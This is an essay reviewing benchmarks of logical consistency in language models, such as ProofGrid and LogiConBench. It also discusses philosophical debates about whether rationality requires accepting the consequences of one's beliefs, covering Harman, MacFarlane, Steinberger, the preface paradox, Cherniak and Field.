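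Length matters less when the model only has to check someone else's derivation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write and check formal proofs. Among the twelve best models, accuracy at checking declined little as proofs got longer. Nearly all of these proofs had at most 150 steps, and each step drew on only a few earlier statements. A checker can take such steps one at a time, while a writer also has to decide which step comes next.

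### More statements

In *LogiConBench*, the average accuracy of the fourteen models on spotting contradictions fell from 67% with two statements to 60% with five. As the number of statements grew, the strongest models caught more of the contradictions but also more often saw contradictions where there were none. Without examples in the prompt, Grok 4 Fast caught 93% of contradictions among two statements and 97% among five, while the share of consistent verdicts it recognised fell from 95% to 75%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

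Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, made the opposite error. When given five statements, it recognised 95% of the consistent cases but only 2% of the contradictory ones, so it must have answered "consistent" almost every time. An average over all fourteen models hides both kinds of error.

The number of statements is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the largest problems in ProofGrid are among the easiest, because each statement leads naturally to another. Suppose the premises are $A_1$, "if $A_1$ then $A_2$", "if $A_2$ then $A_3$" and so on. A model can derive $A_2$, then $A_3$, and continue to the end without planning. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all found the same eight-step proof for one slightly disguised problem of this kind.

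No model solved 40% of the problems in the hardest family, though these are often smaller than problems in the other families. In each one, some statements require at least half of certain items to be selected, while others allow at most half, and these requirements can't all be met. Someone who notices this can prove the contradiction by counting. But ProofGrid expresses the problem in "and", "or", "not" and "if", so the numbers are no longer visible. No small group of statements is contradictory by itself, so a solver has to combine many of them to find the contradiction. This suggests that difficulty depends more on how many statements have to be considered together than on how many there are in total.

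### More connectives

*LogiConBench* found little benefit from using shorter statements, which have fewer *connectives* (words such as "and", "or" and "if" that combine simple statements into complex ones). GPT-5's average score for listing combinations was 34% both on problems with short statements and on the full range of problems. Replacing the content with common-sense claims or obviously false ones also made little difference, apparently because models translated the sentences into symbols first.

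Simplifying the statements seems to have helped GPT-5 much less than shortening the paths between them, at least on this task. But statement length isn't quite the same as the number of connectives, and particular connectives can still cause trouble. Negation is the clearest case. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on double negations and contrapositives than on passive sentences.

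### Contradictions about which came first

Lin and colleagues also tested models without giving them any facts. They took three sets of 20 items with dates and asked models which item in every pair came first. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. Showing this contradiction takes one inference step, from the first two answers to "A comes before C".

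The researchers arranged the items in an order that agreed with most of the answers, then counted the answers that contradicted it and divided by 190, the number of pairs. They only approximated the best possible order because finding it exactly is computationally hard, so the true inconsistency may be somewhat lower than the scores.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
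| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 18.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

Ignorance of the dates doesn't fully explain these contradictions, because someone who knew none of the dates could guess one for each item, stick to the guesses, and never contradict themselves. But knowledge seems to matter, since the larger models were least consistent about ancient items and most consistent about recent ones. GPT-4o's answers about the positions of 20 American cities contained no contradictions. Models probably work out an answer afresh for each pair and get answers that agree when the facts are familiar.

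In another test, the prompt gave ten facts about a family of eleven people, and the model had to infer the other relationships. The longest path between two people had five links. DeepSeek-R1 got 9.8% of the relationships wrong, and o4-mini 2.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 inferred that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

The contradiction between these two answers is easy to see, but it may have been harder to avoid, because the model may have reached each answer through several steps and could have made a mistake in any of them. A score that gives easy inferences more weight therefore depends on whether "easy" describes the step between the two final answers or the whole derivation from what the model was told.

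### Invalid steps that models reject when asked

ProofGrid provides the best evidence that models get very easy inferences wrong. The relevant task has 300 problems in propositional logic. A model may write any step whose conclusion follows from at most five earlier statements. Many proofs failed because of elementary mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 inferred $A_{15}$ from "$A_{16}$ or $A_{15}$". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred $A_4$ from $A_{10}$ and "if $A_4$ then $A_{10}$", which is like concluding that it rained because the ground is wet.

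When the researchers asked about one invalid step from each proof that contained any, the nine models rejected all 928 of their own steps. The models also rated each question's difficulty from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

| Model | Released | Proofs with a step the model rejects | Mean difficulty | Epistemic Stability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 161 (54%) | 1.67 | 0.27 |
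| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 160 (53%) | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 122 (41%) | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 114 (38%) | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 91 (30%) | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 82 (27%) | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 79 (26%) | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 61 (20%) | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 58 (19%) | 1.74 | 0.62 |

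All the steps were invalid, so a model could have got a perfect score by answering "it doesn't follow" every time. But the models also gave suitable counterexamples, which they could hardly have done without understanding the question. The difficulty ratings are less reliable, since nobody checked them against another measure. They also describe how hard a step is to judge by itself, when the model has nothing else to keep track of.

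The last column of the table measures how well one set of a model's judgements agrees with another. Let $f$ be the share of judgements in the first set that conflict with at least one judgement in the second. In this case, $f$ is the share of proofs that contain a step the model rejects. The *Epistemic Stability Index* is

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + \gamma f)}{\log(1 + \gamma)}, \qquad \gamma = 5.$$

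The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof contains one. Because of the logarithm, the first few conflicts lower the index more than later ones do. For GPT-5.2, $f$ is 58/300, or 0.19, and the index is 0.62, whereas subtracting $f$ from 1 would give 0.81.

The paper wrongly treats its index as a probability and concludes that a random GPT-5.2 proof has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with the model's other judgements. The correct figure is 19%. The paper also claims that, for more than half of the models, a proof is more likely than not to contain such a conflict. This is true of only two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

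A model can also score well on the index by not attempting proofs. OpenAI's o3 scores almost twice as high as GPT-5, although it solved 22% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 37%. o3 often returned an empty proof, which contains no invalid steps. Counting only failed proofs doesn't fix this, because an empty proof counts as a failure but contains no conflict. Reports of the index should therefore include the number of proofs the model completed, just as reports of a violation rate should include the number of constraints that applied.

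Long proofs also offer many opportunities for error. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.2 made a logical error in 0.9% of its proof lines and GPT-5 in 4.0%, with the other seven models in between. The estimate for GPT-5.2 implies an average of about 50 lines per proof. If its errors were independent, 37% of its proofs would contain at least one, but the errors were clustered, so only about a fifth of its proofs did.

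The per-line figures are probably the best available estimate of how often strong models get easy inferences wrong while working on harder problems. They don't show that models fail on easy inferences more often than on hard ones, because the task's rules encourage small steps. A model that took fewer, larger steps might have made different mistakes.

### Models that reject their own examples

The same kind of conflict occurs outside logic. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had models produce something with a certain property, such as an example of a concept, and then asked them in a separate prompt whether it had that property. The study covers ten models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, 491 concepts and 3,951 tests. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them.

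An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. On average, the models scored 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. If chance agreement is 50%, a score of 0.89 means that a model rejects about one in twenty of its own examples. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times, about 8% of the results differed from the most common result for the same test.

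Other tests produced much less agreement. Models had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, barely above chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. A low score doesn't show whether the rewritten question or the later answer was wrong, because nobody checks them. If GPT-5.2 accidentally left a correct option in the question, it was right to choose that option later. ProofGrid, by contrast, uses a program to establish that the step is invalid.

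Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions, but within a single model, higher agreement on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The evidence is limited because it comes from only ten models and depends heavily on one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasons and then judges it. A model that tends to approve of whatever it reads could do well on this test and also overlook its own medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency.

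More generally, a model's agreement with its own proof steps can be harmful because a second look can correct an invalid step only if the model rejects that step when asked about it. ProofGrid makes this point but still treats stability as more valuable, since an external checker can catch the errors that the model misses.

### Missing ability or unused ability?

A model that denies an easy consequence may be unable to draw the inference, or it may be able to but fail on that occasion. The 928 rejected steps clearly support the second explanation. The researchers attribute the failures to the strain of writing a long proof, and say competent mathematicians would not make such elementary mistakes. This seems to overrate mathematicians, who do copy a sign wrongly or cite the wrong line in a draft. Some of the models' mistakes look similar. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's inference from $A_{10}$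 to $A_4$ would have been valid if it had cited the premise just before the one it used. The models differ from mathematicians in that they submitted proofs with mistakes they could have found by rereading.

Lack of ability explains failures on the hardest ProofGrid problems better than unused ability does. No model reliably found the proofs, and asking about single steps can't help a model that doesn't know which steps to take. Unused ability therefore mainly explains failures on easy inferences, which is one reason to record those failures separately from failures on hard ones, whatever weight they get in a score.

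When a model answers the question about robins and insects in a separate conversation, the three premises aren't in the prompt. It may be able to draw the inference but fail to recall them. ECF-Bench tested two remedies. One reduced noise by asking the same question repeatedly and combining the answers, and the other reminded the model of the premises before asking about the conclusion. They roughly halved the best models' violation rates, and GPT-4's fell from 18.7% to 9.1%. The abstract reports a combined result for the two remedies, so it doesn't show whether noise or failure to recall the premises was the more important cause.

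If a model can draw an inference but doesn't, reasoning before answering should help, and it usually does. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length, starting from the same base model as V3. In Lin and colleagues' tests about dates, R1 was about a quarter to half as inconsistent as V3. The difference was larger when the prompt supplied coordinates, where V3 got 51% of the east-west comparisons wrong and R1 none. But on the family tree the two were almost equal, at 9.8% for R1 and 10.8% for V3. Reasoning also can't fully replace knowledge, since o4-mini was less consistent about dates than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length.

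Salla and colleagues found a smaller effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of consistent sets by four percentage points in all five models. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 55% to 59%, while accuracy rose from 79% to 82%. If errors were independent, with 5.1 questions per set, this gain in accuracy alone would raise the share of sets with no wrong answers by about six points. The model's consistency therefore improved no more than expected from its higher accuracy. When reasoning about one question, the model did not have its answers to the others, so it had no direct way to make them consistent.

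To find out whether a model has ignored an inference it can make, an evaluator has to ask it about the premises, the conclusion, and whether the conclusion follows. Clark and colleagues' 2023 test did this, and GPT-4 still failed to accept about 7% of the conclusions.

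## Does rationality require accepting everything that follows from one's beliefs?

A violation rate counts an error whenever a model affirms some premises and denies what they entail. Calling this an error assumes that anyone who accepts the premises ought to accept the conclusion, or at least not deny it. Philosophers disagree about what logic requires of belief, and some doubt that it requires anything. Their arguments are mostly about humans.

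### Logical omniscience

The strongest demand is *logical omniscience*, which means believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Nobody meets it, but the usual models of belief build it in. One standard model represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible situations that could be actual as far as that person is concerned. The person believes a statement if it is true in every situation in the set. If the person believes A, and A entails B, then B is also true in every situation in the set, so the person believes B too.

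This argument does not depend on how long the derivation is. Since 17 divides 391 in every possible situation, the model implies that everyone believes 391 is not prime, including people who have never thought about it. A theorist could avoid this by adding impossible situations in which 391 is prime, but would then need a separate account of which impossibilities a person can overlook.

Probability theory has the same feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* discusses a norm for credences proposed by the philosopher Hartry Field. This is the limit described earlier, that doubt about a conclusion ought not to exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. A logical truth needs no premises, so this sum is zero. Field's norm therefore requires certainty about every logical truth, even one that nobody has proved.

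### Harman's challenge

In the 1980s, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people who expect logic to tell them what to believe have confused it with a theory of reasoning. Logic is about relations between statements, while a theory of reasoning is about how people should form and change their beliefs. Steinberger (2017) takes up Harman's challenge to explain how the two are connected in *Consequence and normative guidance*.

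The simplest proposal is that people ought to believe everything their beliefs entail. On ordinary assumptions, this would also rule out inconsistent beliefs. If several beliefs can't all be true, then all but one of them together entail that the remaining one is false. The person would have to believe it is false while already believing it is true.

Harman's first objection is that one may drop a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. *Modus ponens* is the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Harman (1984) accepts that it has no exceptions as a principle of logic, but argues that the corresponding rule for changing beliefs has some. Someone who believes that giraffes are mammals and that mammals lay eggs should stop believing that mammals lay eggs rather than conclude that giraffes do. John Broome found a related problem. Every statement entails itself, so the simple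 proposal implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief.

The next objection is that accepting everything that follows from one's beliefs would *clutter* the mind. "Every robin is a bird" entails "every robin is a bird or the moon is made of cheese", and endless similar statements. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains Harman's reasoning: people have limited cognitive resources and shouldn't waste them on trivial beliefs. Harman applies this only to explicit beliefs, since a person can have many implicit ones without clutter. The objection has little force in a consistency test, because the evaluator has already raised the question. If a model denies the statement "no robin is an insect", it can't be excused on the grounds that the matter wasn't worth considering.

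A third objection is that no finite agent can find all the consequences of its beliefs. Steinberger's example is a theorem that follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic but whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people are obliged to do only what they can do, nobody who accepts the axioms is obliged to believe this theorem. The demand for consistency has the same problem, since a contradiction can be as hard to find as a proof.

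One can question how much this objection establishes. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticises Harman's pattern of arguing that one method of revising beliefs must be the rational one because the other is too hard. The difficulty of a task may excuse someone's failure without showing that they reasoned as well as possible.

Harman also argued that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Suppose someone notices that their beliefs about truth lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "this sentence is false". They may not know which belief to give up. It seems reasonable to keep the beliefs for now and avoid relying on the contradiction.

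Harman's own proposal, in *Change in View* (1986), is much weaker than the simple one. If someone's beliefs *immediately* imply a statement, that can be a reason for them to believe it. Steinberger objects that distant implications can also provide reasons. Someone who learns from a reliable logician that their beliefs entail a surprising theorem has a reason to change their beliefs, even if they can't follow the proof.

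### Bridge principles

John MacFarlane introduced the term *bridge principle* in an unpublished 2004 paper for a principle about what an entailment requires of someone's beliefs. He generated a range of candidates by varying three choices.

One choice is how strong to make the principle, which can concern what people *ought* to believe, what they *may* believe, or what they *have a reason* to believe. Someone who doesn't believe what they ought to has made a mistake, but a reason to believe something can be outweighed by better reasons.

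Another choice is what the "ought" (or "may", or "reason") governs. It can govern only the conclusion, so that if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. It can govern the premises and the conclusion separately, so that if you ought to believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. Or it can govern the whole combination, so that you ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion.

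The remaining choice is between believing the conclusion and merely not disbelieving it, which is compatible with having no opinion. The options combine into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 principles.

The table applies four of these principles to the model that affirmed the three premises about robins but denied the conclusion that no robin is an insect. It treats each as guidance on what the model should do next.

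| Principle | What would put things right | Would "I don't know" about the conclusion be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ought to believe the conclusion, given the premises | Affirming the conclusion | No |
| Ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion | Affirming the conclusion or withdrawing a premise | No |
| Ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion | Ceasing to deny the conclusion or withdrawing a premise | Yes |
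| Has a reason not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion | Affirming the conclusion or withdrawing a premise, unless better reasons outweigh this one | Only if better reasons support it |

The principle in the first row is the simple proposal that Harman attacked. It implies that the person in the giraffe example ought to believe that giraffes lay eggs. A principle that governs premises and conclusion separately avoids this, because nobody ought to believe that mammals lay eggs. But for the same reason, someone can believe that mammals lay eggs and that giraffes are mammals, and deny that giraffes lay eggs, without violating it.

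That person does violate principles that govern the whole combination, but those principles don't specify which belief should change. Steinberger considers it attractive to use logic to rule out certain combinations of beliefs and evidence to choose among the rest.

MacFarlane settled on both of the last two principles in the table. On his view, the model ought not to deny the conclusion about robins while affirming the premises, and it also has a reason to affirm the conclusion. This supports scoring denials and gaps differently, because a denial breaks a strict requirement, whereas an "I don't know" goes against a reason that something else might outweigh.

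### Tests that conflict

MacFarlane turned Harman's objections into tests for the candidate principles and added some tests of his own. A good principle should allow people to drop a premise, and should not require them to fill their minds with trivial consequences or make derivations that no one could carry out. MacFarlane also thought it should be strict about obvious consequences, since a person is wrong to accept the premises of a simple argument and reject its conclusion, whatever their other reasons. And it should rule out believing A and believing B while refusing to take a stand on "A and B". Principles that only forbid disbelief fail this last test.

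An easy way to avoid excessive demands is to limit a principle to entailments that the person recognises. MacFarlane objected that this seems to reward ignorance. Under such a principle, a model may call 391 prime until it learns that 17 × 23 = 391 and sees what follows. The less a thinker knows about logic, the fewer obligations it has, which MacFarlane thought was backwards because we study logic partly to find out what we should have believed all along.

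No principle can pass both of these tests if they apply to it equally. To avoid demanding too much, a principle must be limited to entailments within the thinker's reach, but that limit rewards ignorance.

Steinberger's solution is to distinguish three roles for a norm. A *directive* guides someone deciding what to believe. An *evaluation* measures the result against an ideal standard. An *appraisal* is a basis for praise or blame. He illustrates the difference with the rule that one should always maximise happiness. This might be a correct standard for actions, but it gives little guidance to someone who can't tell which action will do so, and it would be unfair to blame them for a reasonable guess that turns out badly.

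Directives and appraisals have to take a thinker's limits into account, but evaluations don't. So the test for excessive demands applies to directives and appraisals, while MacFarlane's worry about ignorance applies to evaluations. Steinberger argues that Harman was looking for directives, and that MacFarlane and others answered a different question.

On this view, logical omniscience is defensible as a standard of evaluation even though nobody can follow it as advice. An evaluator can therefore use a consistency score to count the false belief about 391 as a departure from the ideal without implying that the model reasoned badly. Using the score to criticise the model's reasoning would be an appraisal, which needs a further argument.

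### Steinberger's principle

Steinberger builds his own directive by repairing the simple proposal one objection at a time. To avoid excessive demands, he limits it to entailments that the person takes to hold. To allow for dropping a premise, he applies it to the whole combination of beliefs. To avoid clutter, he adds that the person must be considering the conclusion or have reason to consider it. Finally, he replaces "ought" with "has reasons". The result is roughly this:

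> Suppose someone judges, as best they can, that some premises entail a conclusion, and they are considering that conclusion or have reason to consider it. Then they have reasons not to believe the premises without also believing the conclusion.

The phrase "best estimation" covers people who have never heard of entailment but can tell what follows from what, and people who rely on a friend who is better at logic.

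Replacing "ought" with "has reasons" seems to make the principle too lenient about obvious consequences. Steinberger replies that the reasons are almost as strict as an "ought" in ordinary cases, where a person has a few beliefs with manageable consequences. The reasons are outweighed only when the person has enough beliefs to expect a mistake among them.

But the number of beliefs is an imperfect guide to where this line falls. Suppose someone believes that 1 < 2, that 2 < 3, and so on up to 9,999 < 10,000, and then learns that "less than" is transitive. The conclusion that 1 < 10,000 depends on thousands of beliefs, but the person has no good reason to doubt it, because none of those beliefs is in doubt. Conversely, some philosophical paradoxes arise from just two or three claims that each seem compelling. For example, you seem to know that you are reading, and you seem unable to know that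 you are not a brain in a vat being fed illusions. Yet if you know that you are reading, it seems that you could infer that you are not such a brain. It may be reasonable to keep believing all of these claims until someone finds the mistake.

### Rules against invalid inferences

Another reply to Harman concerns invalid arguments. Suppose someone knows that every robin is a bird and that the animal in the garden is a bird. These premises don't entail that the animal is a robin, or that it isn't, so either belief is consistent with them. But it would be a logical error to deduce from these premises alone that the animal is a robin. The person may still believe it is one for another reason, such as having seen its red breast.

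A rule of this kind limits how people form beliefs rather than which beliefs they may hold together, so it avoids several of Harman's objections. It never requires anyone to believe an absurd or trivial consequence, or an author to claim that a book is free of errors. It can also be strict, because people seem to have no good excuse for deducing something from premises they think don't entail it.

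The rule has three versions, one for each of the roles Steinberger distinguishes. As an evaluation, it forbids every invalid deduction. As a directive, it forbids deductions that are invalid in the thinker's best estimation. As an appraisal, it forbids deductions that the thinker ought to recognise as invalid, and a student in a logic seminar may be expected to recognise more of these than someone chatting with friends.

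This explains well what went wrong in the ProofGrid proofs, where the models wrote steps that did not follow and rejected the same steps when asked about them separately. But the rule doesn't apply to the robin contradiction as described, because nothing indicates that the model deduced its denial from anything. A rule about invalid inferences can supplement a requirement on combinations of beliefs, but an evaluator who has only a list of verdicts can't use the rule to find fault with those verdicts.

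### The preface paradox

The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, is the hardest case for any strict requirement of consistency. A careful author has good evidence for every claim in a book, but knows that such books nearly always contain a mistake, and says in the preface that at least one claim is surely false. The claims and the preface can't all be true, yet each belief seems reasonable.

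Suppose that the book contains 100 independent claims and the author's credence in each is 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the probability of at least one error is about 0.63. It is reasonable to believe each claim and to doubt that they are all true. In a longer book, the author can be as sure of an error as of any single claim. With 459 claims, the probability of at least one error also exceeds 0.99. The author then has 460 beliefs, each at least 99% likely to be true, that can't all be true together.

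Making these beliefs consistent would not obviously improve them. The author could withdraw the statement in the preface, but that statement is very probably true. Or the author could withdraw one of the book's claims, say the first. The author would still believe that the other claims are all true and that the book contains an error. Together, these beliefs entail that the first claim is false, although the author has excellent evidence that it is true.

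MacFarlane responded by keeping the strict requirement and accepting that the author is in a tragic position, unable to both meet it and follow the evidence. Steinberger prefers to say that the reasons for consistency are outweighed. If beliefs are credences, the conflict disappears, since a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together obeys the laws of probability. Harman would not accept this solution as practical advice, because he thought ordinary people can't reason with degrees of belief.

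Others conclude that consistency is the wrong requirement for yes-or-no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran have proposed a weaker requirement, which is roughly that no alternative set of beliefs would be at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some. If we measure accuracy by the number of wrong verdicts, the writer who made the 100 claims meets this requirement. Each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong, so reversing any of them would raise the expected number of errors, and no alternative could be at least as accurate in every situation.

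The four robin verdicts also pass this test. In the most favourable situations, exactly one of them is wrong, and it could be any of the four. Every other combination of verdicts has at least two errors in some of these situations. The weaker requirement therefore excuses the author, but it also excuses a contradiction that most people would call a mistake.

### Where the requirement comes from

Much of this disagreement depends on why consistency matters. If people ought to believe only what is true, they ought to be consistent, because an inconsistent set of beliefs always includes a falsehood. But inconsistency can be permissible if they ought to believe what their evidence makes likely, as the preface paradox shows. *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* uses this connection to work out which bridge principles follow from norms for belief that we have independent reason to accept.

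Niko Kolodny goes further and denies that there is any separate requirement to be consistent. On his view, someone who believes both a statement and its negation is mistaken because at least one of the beliefs lacks support from the evidence. That belief would be just as mistaken on its own. Giving up the well-supported belief instead would remove the contradiction without making the person more reasonable.

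This is a good explanation of direct contradictions, because evidence can't make both a statement and its negation more likely than not. It doesn't extend to every inconsistent set. If $k$ statements can't all be true, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their probabilities add up to at most $k-1$ and their average is at most

$$\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

The limit is 50% for a statement and its negation, 75% for the four robin verdicts, and about 99% for 100 claims and a preface. The more beliefs a contradiction involves, the more support each of them can have.

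### Scores that count every inconsistent set as a fault

Set-level consistency gives a model no credit for an inconsistent set of answers, however well supported each answer is. The limit above shows when this is unfair. If a benchmark uses sets of five questions, a contradiction among all five answers can be reasonable only if the model's average confidence in them is 80% or less. If only two of the answers contradict each other, the limit for those two is 50%. The preface paradox therefore does not justify a model's contradicting itself in a small set while being 95% sure of each answer. An evaluator needs the model's credences to apply these limits, because yes-or-no verdicts don't include them.

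Consistency scores are more likely to be unfair when they cover a large set of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 unrelated questions, is 99% sure of each answer, and is then asked whether all 100 are correct. If it says no, its 101 answers can't all be right, so it fails the set. If it says yes, it passes, even though the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37% if its errors are independent. Such a score would favour an overconfident model over one that admits it has probably made a mistake. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving out questions about the model's own reliability, or by scoring its answers to them against its stated confidence in the individual claims.

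## Is ignoring an easy consequence a greater fault than ignoring a subtle one?

Consider again the two models that affirm that 391 is prime. One has never looked for a factor, and the other has just affirmed that 17 × 23 = 391. Most people would say that the model with the factors in front of it made the worse mistake. We judge people in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we criticise them for missing the logical consequences of their beliefs, or at least the more obvious ones. But one fault can be "greater" than another in several senses:

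- It can be *further from the ideal*, if the beliefs differ more from those of a perfect reasoner.
- It can be *more blameworthy*, if the reasoner has less of an excuse.
- It can be *more diagnostic*, if it tells an observer more about how the reasoner works and where it will go wrong again.
- It can be *more harmful*, if it does more damage to people who rely on the answer.

An argument that easy misses are worse in one of these senses may fail for the others.

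### Blame and ability

The most familiar argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. The harder a consequence is to see, the less we should blame people for missing it. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, accepts a version of this principle, on which we can't require anyone to make an inference that would take a human longer than the universe will last. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, gives more ordinary cases. We expect a mathematician to recognise relationships that a layperson would miss. A logic teacher can criticise a student for failing to derive a formula with rules the class has covered, but not for failing an exercise that needs concepts the student hasn't met.

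This principle doesn't yet rank the two errors about 391. Anyone who can divide can find the factor 17 by trying seven primes in order, so neither consequence is too hard to draw. Ranking the errors requires a further premise, that blame decreases gradually as the required effort increases. Cherniak offers some support for it. He argues that someone with limited time would be irrational even to try to draw every useful inference, because they usually have better things to do. Skipping seven divisions may therefore be sensible, whereas reading a product that is already on the page takes almost no effort. But blame then depends on the stakes as well as the difficulty, so someone about to publish a table of primes has little excuse for skipping the divisions.

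One can accept all of this and still deny that difficulty makes the belief itself any better. Steinberger distinguishes ideal standards from grounds for blame. On his view, a false belief about 391 falls short of the ideal even if the believer has an excuse. If he is right, the argument from ability supports only a ranking by blame.

Even that ranking depends on how strictly we judge people. Steinberger points out that we can judge them by what they believe about logic or by what we could reasonably expect them to believe. Suppose someone has never realised that a product of two smaller whole numbers can't be prime. On the first, more lenient standard, they have an excuse for calling 391 prime even with its factors in front of them.

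### A minimum for having beliefs

Another argument is that someone who made no easy inferences would have no beliefs to criticise. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Suppose someone who lives below a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, and wants to stay alive. We expect them to leave. If they never drew conclusions of this kind, we could not use their supposed beliefs to predict what they would do, and Cherniak argues that they would not count as having those beliefs.

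If having beliefs required making every useful inference, no human would have any. Many people accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether those axioms entail Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that seem useful to them.

In practice, he says, we rely on a rough theory of which inferences are *feasible* for humans and expect people to make the easier ones. For example, we expect them to get from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p" more readily than from "there is something such that, if it is F, then everything is G" to "if everything is F, then everything is G". Cherniak's *Feasible Inferences* (1981) nevertheless denies that any single inference is compulsory, although our expectations may seem to make missing an easy one worse.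 An agent must be able to make some inferences, but for any given inference there could be an agent who can't make it. *Minimal Rationality* leaves open whether every believer must be able to make the most obvious inferences, such as modus ponens.

This sets a minimum but doesn't rank faults. It resembles an exam that students pass by answering enough questions of their choice, where the pass mark doesn't show which wrong answer is worst. Cherniak sets a higher standard for what people ought to infer, but that standard doesn't rank faults either. It requires every feasible inference that would serve the person's aims, so a useful inference that is barely feasible is required as much as a trivial one.

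Cherniak does rank one pair of failures. Someone who believes that their trumpet playing will anger the landlord, and that they are playing now, should conclude that the landlord will be angry. Cherniak considers it worse to miss this conclusion with both beliefs in mind than to miss it before putting them together. The inference is the same in both cases, and only the availability of the premises differs. That difference depends on how human memory works, and Cherniak grants that other believers might have a different kind of memory.

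In *The Universality of Logic*, Evnine (2001) argues against Cherniak that some inferences are compulsory. He thinks no rational creature could have the human order of difficulty reversed, so that it could do advanced logic but couldn't infer A from "A and B". A rational creature must be able to hold a theory, which means taking several statements together as a unit. To do this, it must see that each statement belongs to the unit and that together they make it up, and these are the usual rules for "and". He argues similarly for modus ponens. To understand an inference, a creature must see the conclusion as conditional on the premises, so it needs some notion of "if" that takes it from the premises to the conclusion.

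If Evnine is right, these few rules are *constitutive* of reasoning, meaning that someone who ignores them isn't reasoning, just as someone who ignores how the pieces move isn't playing chess. Traffic rules are different, because a person who breaks one is still driving. Evnine calls his arguments highly provisional, and holding a theory may not require as much understanding as he supposes.

His conclusion also concerns abilities, and a single slip doesn't show that an ability is missing. ProofGrid's models rejected their own invalid proof steps when asked about them, so they could make the relevant judgements. A model that failed nearly every easy inference about robins would more plausibly fall below the minimum for a reasoner. But if it had no beliefs about robins, an evaluator could no longer say that its beliefs about them contradict each other.

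### Field's restriction to obvious entailments

The philosopher Hartry Field's norm for credences, described earlier, limits how much someone ought to doubt a conclusion, given their doubts about the premises. In *What Is the Normative Role of Logic?*, Field (2009) imposes this limit only when the premises obviously entail the conclusion and all of these statements are in question.

Part of the reason for the restriction is that nobody could satisfy the norm without it. The unrestricted norm requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth. Field points out that any computable rule that meets this requirement in the language of arithmetic also gives probability 1 to something that contradicts a very weak theory of arithmetic. This limit applies to any computer program, however powerful the machine that runs it.

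Some inconsistent beliefs also seem rational. Before Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous function that maps a line segment onto a whole square, any rational person would have thought such a function impossible. That opinion was inconsistent with accepted beliefs about sets, but Field considers it eminently rational.

On this view, the model that had just affirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 violates a requirement of rationality when it calls 391 prime. The model that never looked for a factor violates one only if the factors should have been obvious to it. The view goes further than treating subtle contradictions as smaller faults, because it doesn't count a sufficiently subtle one as a failure of rationality at all.

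For Field, an obvious entailment is one that the agent *ought* to see, and which entailments these are depends on both the person assessed and the person assessing them. This makes the restriction to obvious entailments flexible, but it also means that the restriction can't explain why missing an easy entailment is a fault. Saying that people should respect the entailments they ought to see comes close to assuming the answer.

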